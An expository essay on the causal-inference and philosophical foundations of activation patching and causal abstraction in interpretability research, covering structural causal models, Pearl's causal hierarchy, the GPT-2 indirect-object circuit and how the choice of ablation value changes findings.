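# Causal inference and the philosophy of causation behind activation patching and causal abstraction

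## Networks as causal models: the background

Activation patching and causal abstraction are methods for finding which part of a neural network produces a given behaviour. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks compute their answers. In both methods, a researcher changes a value inside the network while it processes an input and measures how the output changes. In activation patching, the new value is the one the same part of the network took on a different input. In causal abstraction, the researcher also writes down a small algorithm that the network might be running and checks whether changes inside the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

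Much of the thinking behind these experiments comes from other fields. Statisticians and epidemiologists had worked out how to ask what share of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate step. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had built a formal language for causes and interventions, and philosophers had argued for decades over whether causes are simply the things one could manipulate to change an effect. Interpretability researchers drew on this work to support localization claims, which are claims that a particular component or set of components in a network is responsible for a behaviour.

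### What a transformer computes

Nearly all recent language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model predicts "Mary".

For each token, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as an embedding, which encodes the token and its position, and each layer adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

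A layer usually has two parts. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that transforms the vector at each position separately. The other is a set of attention heads, which move information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector for the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector for each position up to and including it. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to the value at that position. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head's output at position i is

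W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where W_V and W_O are matrices that training has fixed. When Aᵢⱼ is large, researchers say that the head "attends" from i to j. Textbook descriptions join the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as running each head on its own and adding up the outputs. The point matters for everything that follows, because it lets a researcher replace the output of one head and leave its neighbours in the layer alone.

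All the numbers that the network computes on the way are activations. They change with every input, while the matrices stay as they are. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the residual stream at the last position into one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the model's probability for a token is proportional to e raised to its logit. It follows that

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log [ p(Mary) / p(John) ]

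The left-hand side is the logit difference, the usual measure of success on the sentence above. A difference of zero means the model assigns the two names equal probability, and a difference of 3.56 means it assigns Mary about 35 times the probability of John. Raising both logits by the same amount leaves the difference unchanged, so it measures only how probable one name is relative to the other.

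### Removing parts, before the causal vocabulary

The simplest way to learn what a part does is to remove it and see what fails. Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what animals or patients can no longer do after it is damaged, and researchers studying artificial networks deliberately borrowed this method. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) introduces ablation as a technique from neuroscience, and *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) starts from research on the nervous systems of fruit flies and vertebrates. In an artificial network, ablation takes a line or two of code. The researcher overwrites a component's activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and runs the network again.

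Researchers were intervening on the parts of neural networks long before transformers. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner trace the practice to the connectionist research of the 1980s, which found that disabling units at random made performance decline gradually, much as it does in damaged brains. Later studies targeted particular units suspected of having a particular role. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) write that some researchers in the same early period had a different motive and pruned networks to make them small enough to read by hand. Between 2017 and 2019, others forced single neurons on or off in word embeddings, image generators and translation systems. Several groups, including Voita and colleagues in 2019, reported that they could switch off many attention heads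 with little loss of performance.

"Ablation" has a second meaning in machine learning. Engineers also run ablation studies, in which they remove a module from a new design to show that the module improves it. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) distinguishes this practice from ablation in the neuroscientific sense, which is done to learn how a network works inside. Only the neuroscientific sense is relevant here.

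Suppose a researcher zeroes one attention head and accuracy on some task drops from 90% to 60%. She can conclude that the network, as it stands, does worse on this task when zeros replace that head's output. This causal claim is sound but narrow, because she still does not know what information the head carried, or whether it affects the output directly or through a later head. If accuracy had stayed at 90%, she could not have concluded that the head was unused, since another head might have done the same job. Using zeros is also a problem in itself, because later parts of the network may have come to depend on the head's usual output. And in networks that spread each feature over many neurons, with each neuron taking part in several features, removing one neuron disturbs several features at once.

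*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, distinguishes ablation from patching by saying that ablation is used to find the causal importance of components, and patching to find the causal relationships between them. This fairly describes how people have mostly used the two, but it is less convincing as a difference between the operations, since a researcher can also ablate one head and look at the effect on a later head instead of the output.

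### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes it from its direct causes. A standard example, also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, has three variables: air pressure, the reading of a barometer, and whether a storm comes. Pressure determines both the reading and the storm, so an observer will see that low readings go with storms. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside and overrides the function that normally computes it. If someone pushes the barometer's needle down by hand, the reading no longer depends on the pressure, and the storm is unaffected because its function does not include the reading. Pearl writes an intervention that sets X to x as do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing that X equals x.

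*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a deterministic causal model as a set of variables, their possible values, and one mechanism for each variable. Y is a direct cause, or parent, of X if, for some setting of all the other variables, changing Y alone changes the output of X's mechanism. A "hard" intervention on X replaces its mechanism with a constant, while a "soft" intervention replaces it with some other function.

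A neural network easily fits this definition. Each activation is a variable, its mechanism is the arithmetic that computes it, and the input comes from outside. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) remarked that networks can be "trivially interpreted as SCMs" (structural causal models), and gave a short proof for feedforward networks, in which every arrow runs from a lower layer to a higher one. They credited the observation to earlier work. Networks with loops need more care, but they can be unrolled in time so that each step has its own variables. A transformer computing a single prediction has no loops.

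A made-up network with one input u and three computed values shows what the reading buys:

- a = 2u
- b = a + u
- y = a + b

With u = 1, the values are a = 2, b = 3 and y = 5. Ablating a is the intervention do(a = 0). The input stays at 1, b falls to 1 because its mechanism still runs with the new value of a, and y falls from 5 to 1. Of this drop of 4, 2 comes directly from a and 2 comes through b. The total drop in y is a real effect, but it combines the two routes. Writing out the model makes both routes visible and shows that they could be separated by a second intervention that holds b at 3 while a is set to 0.

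Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted to know how much each input feature affects the output, so they eliminated the hidden neurons by substitution and kept a reduced model with only inputs and outputs. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) also treats networks as structural causal models to study the influence of input features. A localization claim instead requires keeping the hidden variables and intervening on them.

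In most sciences, the causal graph is hard to establish. An epidemiologist has to argue that one variable affects another, and can never see the same patient both with and without the drug. Statisticians call this second difficulty the fundamental problem of causal inference. Neither difficulty arises inside a network, where the program is the causal graph and a researcher can run the same input under any intervention as often as she likes. But because the graph is already given, describing a network as a causal model explains nothing by itself. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues concede that the causal facts about a network are known from the start at the level of individual numbers and weights. Researchers still have to find out which of the many variables to group together and which of them matter for a given behaviour. The same network yields one causal model if the variables are neurons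 and another if they are whole attention heads.

James Woodward supplied the best-known account of why interventions should reveal causes. In Millière and Buckner's formulation, X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability distribution of Y, with all other variables held fixed. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it may affect Y only through X. If a doctor hands out a useless pill and patients recover because they expect to, the intervention is not surgical, because the recovery came through their expectations and not through the drug. The intervention need not be one that people could carry out, so the account also covers causes that nobody could ever manipulate, such as the moon's pull on the tides. Critics have long objected that the definition is circular because manipulation is itself a causal notion. *Methodology,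 ontology, and interventionism* (Woodward, 2015) presents the account as a contribution to method and not as a theory of what causation ultimately is, which is enough for interpretability. Networks suit the account unusually well because overwriting an activation in memory can alter the output only through that activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues cite Woodward, alongside Pearl, for their definition of an intervention.

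### The running example: indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain one natural behaviour of a real language model from start to finish. They studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The task, indirect object identification (IOI), is to complete the sentence with the name of the person who receives the drink. A model can do this by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Across 100,000 such sentences, generated from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

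A sentence like this is the clean prompt, the input that shows the behaviour. For a counterfactual prompt, Wang and colleagues kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Kate gave a drink to". No name repeats, so the prompt no longer contains the information that singles out one answer. Other researchers have swapped the two original names instead, and the choice of counterfactual affects the results.

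The published circuit, meaning the subset of components that Wang and colleagues claim carries out the behaviour, contains 26 of the 144 heads. It is easiest to follow from the output backwards:

- Three *name mover heads* work at the last token, "to". They attend to the earlier names, mostly to "Mary", and copy the name they attend to into the prediction.
- Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for "subject") keep the name movers off "John". They attend from the last token to the second "John", and what they add to the residual stream changes the name movers' queries so that these give John less weight.
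- *Duplicate token heads* detect the repetition. At the second "John" they attend to the first and pass on where it was. *Induction heads*, with the help of *previous token heads*, arrive at the same information by another route. These three groups have nine heads between them.
- Two *negative name mover heads* push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.
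- Eight *backup name mover heads* mostly take up the copying only when someone knocks out the regular name movers, an awkward fact for any method that tests one head at a time.

The evidence for these roles goes beyond the drop in performance that an ablation study would report. To test whether the name movers copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. They also predicted that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model chose the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. They admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

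When they replaced the attention outputs outside the circuit with averages from the counterfactual prompts, 87% of the logit difference remained. But they left the MLPs untouched, and the model cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are removed. Their claim is therefore about which attention heads matter when the MLPs are working. GPT-2 small was already a small model in 2022, but researchers still test their methods on this circuit, including Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

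### Who brought the outside ideas in

By 2019, researchers were switching off neurons, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues had described networks as causal models. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues had gone beyond removal by altering the internal states of a recurrent language model, which improved its grammar. But there was still no general method for assigning effects to internal components.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applies a method from statistics and epidemiology to language models. Vig, Gehrmann, Yonatan Belinkov and most of the others in the group were computer scientists, but Daniel Nevo is a statistician. Mediation analysis separates the direct and indirect effects of a cause. For example, a drug may affect patients' recovery directly and also give them headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches may affect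 their recovery too. The aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators and asked how much of GPT-2's gender bias passes through each, in prompts such as "The nurse said that". They cite Pearl's 2001 paper on direct and indirect effects and the earlier 1992 paper by James Robins and Sander Greenland, so the borrowing is documented. Mueller and colleagues date the wider popularity of causal methods in interpretability to this work.

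Causal abstraction entered the study of neural networks through linguistics and philosophy. Atticus Geiger, then a doctoral student in linguistics at Stanford, and Christopher Potts, a linguist there, published *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* with Kyle Richardson, who works on natural language processing (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020). The paper concerns how negation reverses entailment, so that "dance" entails "move" but "not move" entails "not dance". They wrote this as a short algorithm with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words. They then swapped internal states of BERT, a language model from Google, between inputs to test whether any state served as that variable, and found one that did on large subsets of their examples. They cite Vig and colleagues as earlier work on interventions.

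Thomas Icard, a Stanford philosopher who had written on the logic of such entailments, then joined Geiger, Potts and Hanson Lu. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) connected the swapping experiments to a formal theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. Researchers on causality had developed that theory without language models in mind. Geiger and colleagues suggested that the hypotheses to test could come from linguistics and cognitive science. Vaidvanathan and colleagues credit activation patching to both groups, and Wang and colleagues describe their own tracing method, path patching, as a generalization of Vig and colleagues' method.

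## Deciding what kind of causal claim is being made

The sentence "this head causes the model to answer Mary" has at least three readings. The head's activation may simply go along with that answer. The answer may tend to change when a researcher overwrites the activation. Or it may be that, on one particular prompt, the model would have answered differently if the activation had been different. Pearl (2018) describes a three-level hierarchy of causal questions, and each reading belongs to its own level:

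1. *Association*: what does seeing X tell an observer about Y?
2. *Intervention*: what happens to Y if someone sets X?
3. *Counterfactual*: given what X and Y actually were in this case, what would Y have been if X had been different?

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented medical example in which observational and interventional probabilities support opposite conclusions about a drug. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody received it. The drug helps people with a natural resistance to the disease and harms everyone else. It looks good in the observational data because doctors prescribe it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant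 people develop in this population.

A counterfactual question about the same population is whether the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug. No trial can answer it directly, since nobody can treat those patients now. Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

- *Abduction*: use what happened to infer the background conditions of the case. Given that a patient went untreated and died, the chance that he was resistant is about 2%.
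- *Action*: replace the mechanism of the variable in question with the new value. Here, treatment becomes "yes".
- *Prediction*: run the model forward under the inferred background conditions. The drug saves every resistant patient and no others, so about 2% of these patients would have lived.

### One small network at every level

A network with two inputs and one hidden value is enough to show what the levels amount to inside a machine:

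- h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = 2h + x₂

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On the input (3, 1), the network computes h = 2 and y = 5. Suppose each input is either 1 or 3 and all four combinations are equally common.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | y | y after setting h to 0 | y after setting h to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
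| (3, 1) | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 7 |

If we only observe h, y averages 5 when h is 2 and about 2.33 when h is 0, a gap of 2.67. If we set h to 2 and then to 0 ourselves, y averages 6 and 2, a gap of 4. The association understates the effect because x₂ both lowers h and raises y.

The counterfactual question concerns a single run. The network received (3, 1) and produced 5, and the question is what it would have produced if h had been 0. The researcher doesn't need to infer the background conditions (the abduction step) because they are the two inputs, which she already knows. She sets h to 0, reruns the network on the same inputs and gets y = 1.

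Abduction would be a nontrivial step if she had lost the input. Suppose she knows only that h was 0 and y was 3, and wants to know what y would have been with x₂ = 1. The answer is 1 if the input was (1, 3) and 5 if it was (3, 3). The best she could do is give each answer a probability of one half. The doctor who does not know whether his patient was resistant has the same problem.

### The hierarchy theorem

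Bareinboim and colleagues prove that facts at one level are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher level. Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard worked on the proof and also co-wrote *Causal Abstraction*, so this part of the theory reached interpretability through shared authors as well as citations.

Their illustration has two models of a treatment. In both, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, and the rest die, so a trial finds no effect. In the first model, the treatment does nothing and a hidden coin flip decides who recovers. In the second, the coin decides how a patient responds to the treatment. If it lands heads, he recovers only if treated, and if it lands tails, he recovers only if untreated. No trial, however large, can distinguish the two models, but they disagree about a patient who was treated and died. According to the first,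 he would have died without the treatment too, and according to the second, he would have lived.

The theorem generalizes this to models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no loops. Among these, the models in which the levels collapse into one another have measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. In one exception, X is a coin flip and Y copies X, so experiments settle every counterfactual. Researchers can also sometimes use data from one level to answer questions at the next by adding assumptions, such as which variables depend on which.

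Patching experiments can support counterfactual claims about a network even though they are interventions, because the theorem is about what follows from data when the mechanisms are unknown. Bareinboim and colleagues say that anyone who has the fully specified model can compute every quantity at every level, and they mention Newtonian physics as a field where simulation might supply the answers. A researcher with access to a network's weights is in that position, as if she could read each patient's coin in the treatment example.

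### Whether patching reaches the third level

Geiger and colleagues emphasize in *Causal Abstraction* that the small-scale variables of a network, unlike those of weather, brains or economies, can be measured and manipulated "with perfect precision and accuracy". They conclude that claims about a network's structure should meet the highest standard of experimental falsification.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more worried about claims that go beyond the evidence. They work through the example of a chat model that refuses harmful requests:

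- *Association.* A researcher labels prompts by whether the model refused and finds that a layer's activations predict the label. She may say that refusal is decodable from this layer. She may not say that the layer computes refusal.
- *Intervention.* She overwrites the activations at that layer and the refusal rate changes. She may say that intervening here changes refusal under the conditions she tested. She may not say that she has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
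- *Counterfactual.* She takes one prompt that did jailbreak the model and asks what change in activation would have made it refuse. An answer licenses a claim about that run, and other prompts would need further argument.

They also match common methods to the level of evidence each produces. One of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, is a small second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few "features" drawn from a long list. Another, automated interpretability, uses a language model to write a short description of what each feature responds to.

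| Method | What researchers would like to conclude | What the evidence supports | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | The features correspond to a unique set of concepts | A sparse set of features reconstructs the activations well | Association |
| Automated interpretability | The feature stands for the concept in its description | The description predicts when the feature is active on new text | Association |
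| Circuit discovery | The circuit is a key mediator of the behaviour | Ablating the circuit changes behaviour on the tested prompts | Intervention |

Joshi and colleagues argue that the conclusions in the second column often need counterfactual reasoning, and they checked the wording of 50 papers for such gaps. They place activation patching at the level of intervention too. If someone patches head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (head 6 in layer 9, one of the name movers) and the completion changes, the result supports a claim about that intervention on those prompts, but it does not establish that head 9.6 is the mechanism for indirect object identification.

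Their argument that patching stops short of counterfactuals depends on abduction. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and a researcher asks what it would have output if layer 5 had held its activations from "The Colosseum is in". They say patching carries out the action step but lacks the structural model needed for abduction and prediction. They conclude that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are "L2 claims narrated counterfactually", where L2 is the level of intervention.

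This seems too strict for activations. Abduction, as they describe it, means inferring what else about the model's internal state, beyond the recorded activations, led to "Paris", but with fixed weights and a known prompt there is nothing else to infer. The network itself is the structural model, and the patched run is the prediction. The researcher can answer the jailbreak question in the same way, by trying replacement activations on that prompt until one of them produces a refusal. Joshi and colleagues themselves call it an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers.

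Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so a causal claim about generated text must also hold those random draws fixed. Otherwise, a jailbroken model might refuse on a second run even without an intervention. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring logits, which involve no sampling.

The other qualification is that researchers often average a patching effect over many prompts, and the average may not match the effect on any of them. In the small network, setting h to 0 lowers y by 1 on average, but y falls by 4 on the input (3, 1) and does not change on the other three. In the second treatment model, the average effect is zero even though the treatment determines every patient's outcome. A researcher can avoid this problem by reporting the effect on each prompt, but still has to find out whether the effects carry over to untried prompts.

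Much of what is right in the warning does not depend on the levels. Saying "the mechanism" implies that there is only one. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the problem with moving from "a circuit" to "the circuit" is that the evidence has not ruled out alternatives, not that the levels are mismatched. A result on one set of prompts may also fail to hold on another, whatever its level.

### Activations and concepts

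The disagreement looks more serious when the question is about concepts. Suppose someone asks whether the model would have refused *if it had recognized the request as harmful*. A patching experiment shows what happens when certain activations are replaced with others. To use that result to answer the question, the researcher has to claim that those activations are the model's recognition of harm, and nothing in the weights is labelled that way.

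The same gap appears in the small network. A natural description of h is "how far x₁ exceeds x₂". Suppose we ask what y would have been on the input (3, 1) if x₁ had not exceeded x₂. Setting h to 0 gives y = 1. Lowering x₁ to 1 also gives h = 0 and y = 1. Raising x₂ to 3 gives h = 0 too, but y = 3. All three calculations are correct, and the network's computation doesn't determine which one answers the question, because "x₁ does not exceed x₂" describes several different changes.

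Abduction is no longer trivial when the claim is about concepts. The researcher knows the mechanism that computes each activation, but the variable "recognized as harmful" and its mechanism are her own hypothesis, and rival hypotheses may fit every experiment she has run. This is much closer to the situation the hierarchy theorem describes. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask for identifiability, meaning that the evidence and assumptions should narrow the answer to one hypothesis or a known class of equivalent ones.

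On this reading, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The precision Geiger and colleagues point to applies to single activations, while the strongest cases in *Position* involve concepts such as honesty and refusal. One extra run can establish a counterfactual such as "on this prompt, replacing this head's output with its value from another prompt would have changed the answer." Establishing that "the model would have answered differently had it not detected the repeated name" also requires an argument that the head's output represents the detection of that name.

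### The objection that networks have no noise

Some critics doubt that a network counts as a structural causal model. Textbook models often give each variable its own random disturbance, independent of the others, to represent whatever the investigator has not measured. These unmeasured factors explain why two patients with identical records can respond differently to the same drug. A network has no such disturbances. The critics argue that if causal models require them, counterfactuals about networks have no defined meaning.

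The general definition does not include this requirement. In *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen treat Pearl's model "with Independent Errors" as one class of causal model, alongside another due to James Robins. Bareinboim and colleagues use a definition that requires background variables with a probability distribution, but allows several mechanisms to share a background variable and background variables to depend on one another. For a network, the input can serve as the background variable, and the set of prompts under study gives its distribution, as the four equally common inputs do for the small network.

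Others leave probability out. Geiger and colleagues do so because the networks they study are deterministic. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) also starts from a standard definition without probabilities. If a model of this kind has no loops, the background values determine all the other values.

Beckers and colleagues address a different problem from the one deterministic networks pose, although critics have cited their paper as the repair those networks need. Total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds, including LDL and HDL. If those were the only two, nobody could set LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, because 120 and 70 add up to 190. Standard causal models allow every variable to be set at once, so they cannot contain a whole together with its parts. The paper adds a list of permitted combinations and an operation that disconnects a variable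 from its usual cause.

They illustrate the operation with temperature. Suppose the weather fixes the temperature at 35 °C and heatstroke occurs from 40 °C. Setting the Fahrenheit variable to 104 while the weather still holds the Celsius variable at 35 is impossible, because 104 °F equals 40 °C. Once the Celsius variable is disconnected from the weather, the conversion between the scales sets it to 40 and heatstroke follows.

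Interpretability researchers sometimes put neurons and a feature computed from those neurons into one causal model. If the feature is defined as the sum of two neurons' activations, setting it to 5 does not determine either activation. Beckers and colleagues call such an intervention ambiguous. A researcher who wants to change a feature or a concept therefore has to say which of the possible changes to the activations she means.

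## Choosing what to put in place of an activation

Two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University had used cholesterol much earlier, to show that an instruction to change a variable can leave open what to do. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, suppose that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, that HDL cholesterol prevents it, and that researchers know only about the total. In simple made-up numbers:

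- total = LDL + HDL
- risk = LDL − HDL

"Raise total cholesterol by 10" has no single effect on risk because it can mean different interventions. A diet can raise the total by raising LDL by 10, which raises the risk by 10, or by raising HDL by 10, which lowers the risk by 10.

In Spirtes and Scheines's invented population, about 48% of people have heart disease. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" through high LDL and low HDL raises this to 80%, while doing so through low LDL and high HDL lowers it to 10%. To describe the effect of a medium total, they accept giving both numbers, weighting them by how likely each route is, or saying "can't tell". A randomized trial would mislead by giving only one number, and its data would not show that the result depended on the drug used. The ambiguity is harmless if heart disease depends only on the total, because both routes then have the same effect,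 which Spirtes and Scheines call determinate.

Epidemiologists have argued over the same problem in studies of body weight. Hernán (2016), in *Does water kill?*, reviews consistency, a condition that must hold before we can interpret a number as a causal effect. Consistency requires a well-defined treatment, though *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that the treatment may have different versions if the differences don't meaningfully change its effect. Obesity seems to fail this test, since exercise and liposuction could bring someone to the same weight but affect lifespan differently. Hernán concludes that "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that, by this standard, high blood pressure could not count as a cause either.

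Consistency applies to mediators too. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses a trial that compared rehabilitation with advice alone and estimated how much of the benefit to patients' legs came from greater physical activity. The calculation assumes that every way of reaching a given level of activity helps the legs equally, which is at best approximately true.

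Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, rejects Hernán's conclusion. He argues that do(obesity = x) changes only obesity, so its effect does not depend on whether diet or exercise caused the change. Similarly, people discuss how air pressure affects the size of a balloon without saying what raised the pressure. But Pearl agrees that an instruction such as "paint the wall red or blue" has a range of effects without further assumptions.

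In a network, do(a = v) is well defined, even by Hernán's standard, once a researcher has chosen the vector v. The instruction "remove this head" leaves v unspecified, just as "paint the wall red or blue" leaves the colour unspecified, except that v has infinitely many possible values.

The small network from earlier has h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y = 2h + x₂, where each input is 1 or 3. Over the four possible input pairs, h is 2 once and 0 three times, so its mean is 0.5.

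| What replaces h | y on the input (3, 1), normally 5 | Average squared change in y over all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1 | 4 |
| The mean, 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| The value of h on a randomly chosen input | 1 or 5 | 6 |

All three count as removing h. The random value does the most damage on average because it often disturbs the three inputs where h was already 0.

### What each replacement measures

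Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can hurt performance. It can delete information about the current prompt, which is the effect researchers usually want to measure, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. If a head normally signals that John is the repeated name and the replacement signals Mary, the model may do worse than with no signal.

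Replacing an activation with *zero* shows what the network would do if the component added nothing to the residual stream. It requires no data and is the same operation on every task. But it removes any constant part of the component's output that later layers rely on, and zero is an arbitrary reference point, as Wang and colleagues noted.

Replacing an activation with its *mean over a dataset* keeps the constant part and removes what varies between prompts, so it measures how much that variation matters. The result depends on the dataset. An average over IOI sentences still contains the information that a name comes next, while an average over general web text would probably lose most of it. The mean can also be a value the activation never takes, such as 0 for a neuron that is always 1 or −1, each equally often.

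Researchers can replace an activation with a value that the same component actually produces on a randomly chosen prompt. The experiment then shows what happens when one part of the network carries information about one prompt and the rest carries information about another. This combination may be incoherent. The result also varies with the prompt drawn, so researchers average over many draws.

Researchers can replace an activation with its value from a matched counterfactual prompt. For example, "The Colosseum is in" has the same grammar as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and calls for the same type of answer. Patching between the two shows how much a component contributes to the difference between the model's outputs. Li and Janson think the method is popular mainly because the shared words reduce conflicts between the patched value and the rest of the network. However, researchers have to construct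 the pairs separately for each task, and some behaviours have no obvious counterpart. The prompts must also match token for token. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching experiments to replaced and misspelled words because the other corruptions change the number of tokens. Because a matched prompt depends on the original, its activations may also still carry useful information about the original.

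A researcher can add *Gaussian noise* to the embeddings of key words such as "Eiffel Tower", which alters the activations that depend on them. She then usually restores one component's clean activation to see how much of the right answer returns. This procedure, called causal tracing, shows which activations help recover the answer when noise obscures the subject, and it needs no matched prompt. But the network was not trained on such embeddings, and the noise does not supply an alternative answer to compare with the right one in a logit difference.

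*An optimized constant.* Li and Janson propose using whichever constant does the least harm. For a component A, they look for

a* = argmin_a E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the model's normal output on a prompt X, M_A(X, a) is its output with A set to a, L measures how far the two differ, and E is the average over the task's prompts. They find a* approximately by gradient descent. It shows how well the model could do the task without any information from A about the current prompt. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage. Zero and the mean are constants themselves, and the damage from a random value is an average over constants, none of which does better than a*. In the small network, the optimized constant for squared error is simply the mean, because everything after h is linear.

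The differences are large in a real network. Li and Janson replaced the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small one at a time on the IOI task. For the median component, the optimized constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as a random input and 33% as much as the mean. The constant deletes as much information about the prompt as the other replacements do, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the others to spoofing. On that reading, spoofing accounts for almost nine-tenths of the effect of zero ablation on the median component.

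Whether this makes the optimized constant the best choice depends on the question. Because the researcher fitted the constant to the task, it can carry information about that task, though not about an individual prompt. If she fits constants for hundreds of excluded components at once, some of the performance she credits to the remaining circuit may come from the constants. Li and Janson acknowledge that their method reduces spoofing but doesn't eliminate it.

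### How the choice changes the findings

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared Gaussian noise with matched prompts, using 145 pairs of factual prompts and GPT-2 XL. They restored the clean outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, in line with an earlier claim that factual recall happens in the model's early-middle MLP layers, but the peak was hardly visible with matched prompts. Across several choices of how many layers to restore together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, matched prompts gave the sharper result.

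Results on the IOI circuit suggest an explanation. On 500 clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", which makes John the right answer, the heads showed the same attention pattern with the names exchanged. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads put 26% of their attention on Mary and 21% on John. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the entire logit difference in the swapped prompts but only about half of it in the noisy ones. The noise seems to have disrupted the mechanism as well as removing information, although Zhang and Nanda call their evidence tentative.

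Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of metric can hide a component. Head 11.10 is a negative name mover, so restoring it should make the right answer less likely. In the swapped prompts, that answer already had an average probability of only 0.03, which left little room for it to fall. The head's effect was −0.022, too small to reach the detection cut-off of about −0.027. They did detect the head using the logit difference, which has no such floor. They therefore recommend the logit difference, along with matched prompts where possible. They also advise trying different tokens to corrupt, because they missed most of the name movers when they changed the second "John" but found all three with almost every method when they changed the two original names.

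In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined circuit faithfulness, which is how well the behaviour survives when a researcher ablates everything outside a finished circuit. Wang and colleagues, for example, had reported that their IOI circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference. Miller and colleagues identify six choices behind such a figure, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to overwrite a component's whole output or only the signal along particular connections. No two of the seven published studies they compared had made all the same choices.

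In a retest of the IOI circuit, replacing activations with values from individual three-name prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages over such prompts. Ablating at every token position, rather than only at those outside the circuit, also lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. When the test ablated connections at specific token positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because that test best matches the published hypothesis.

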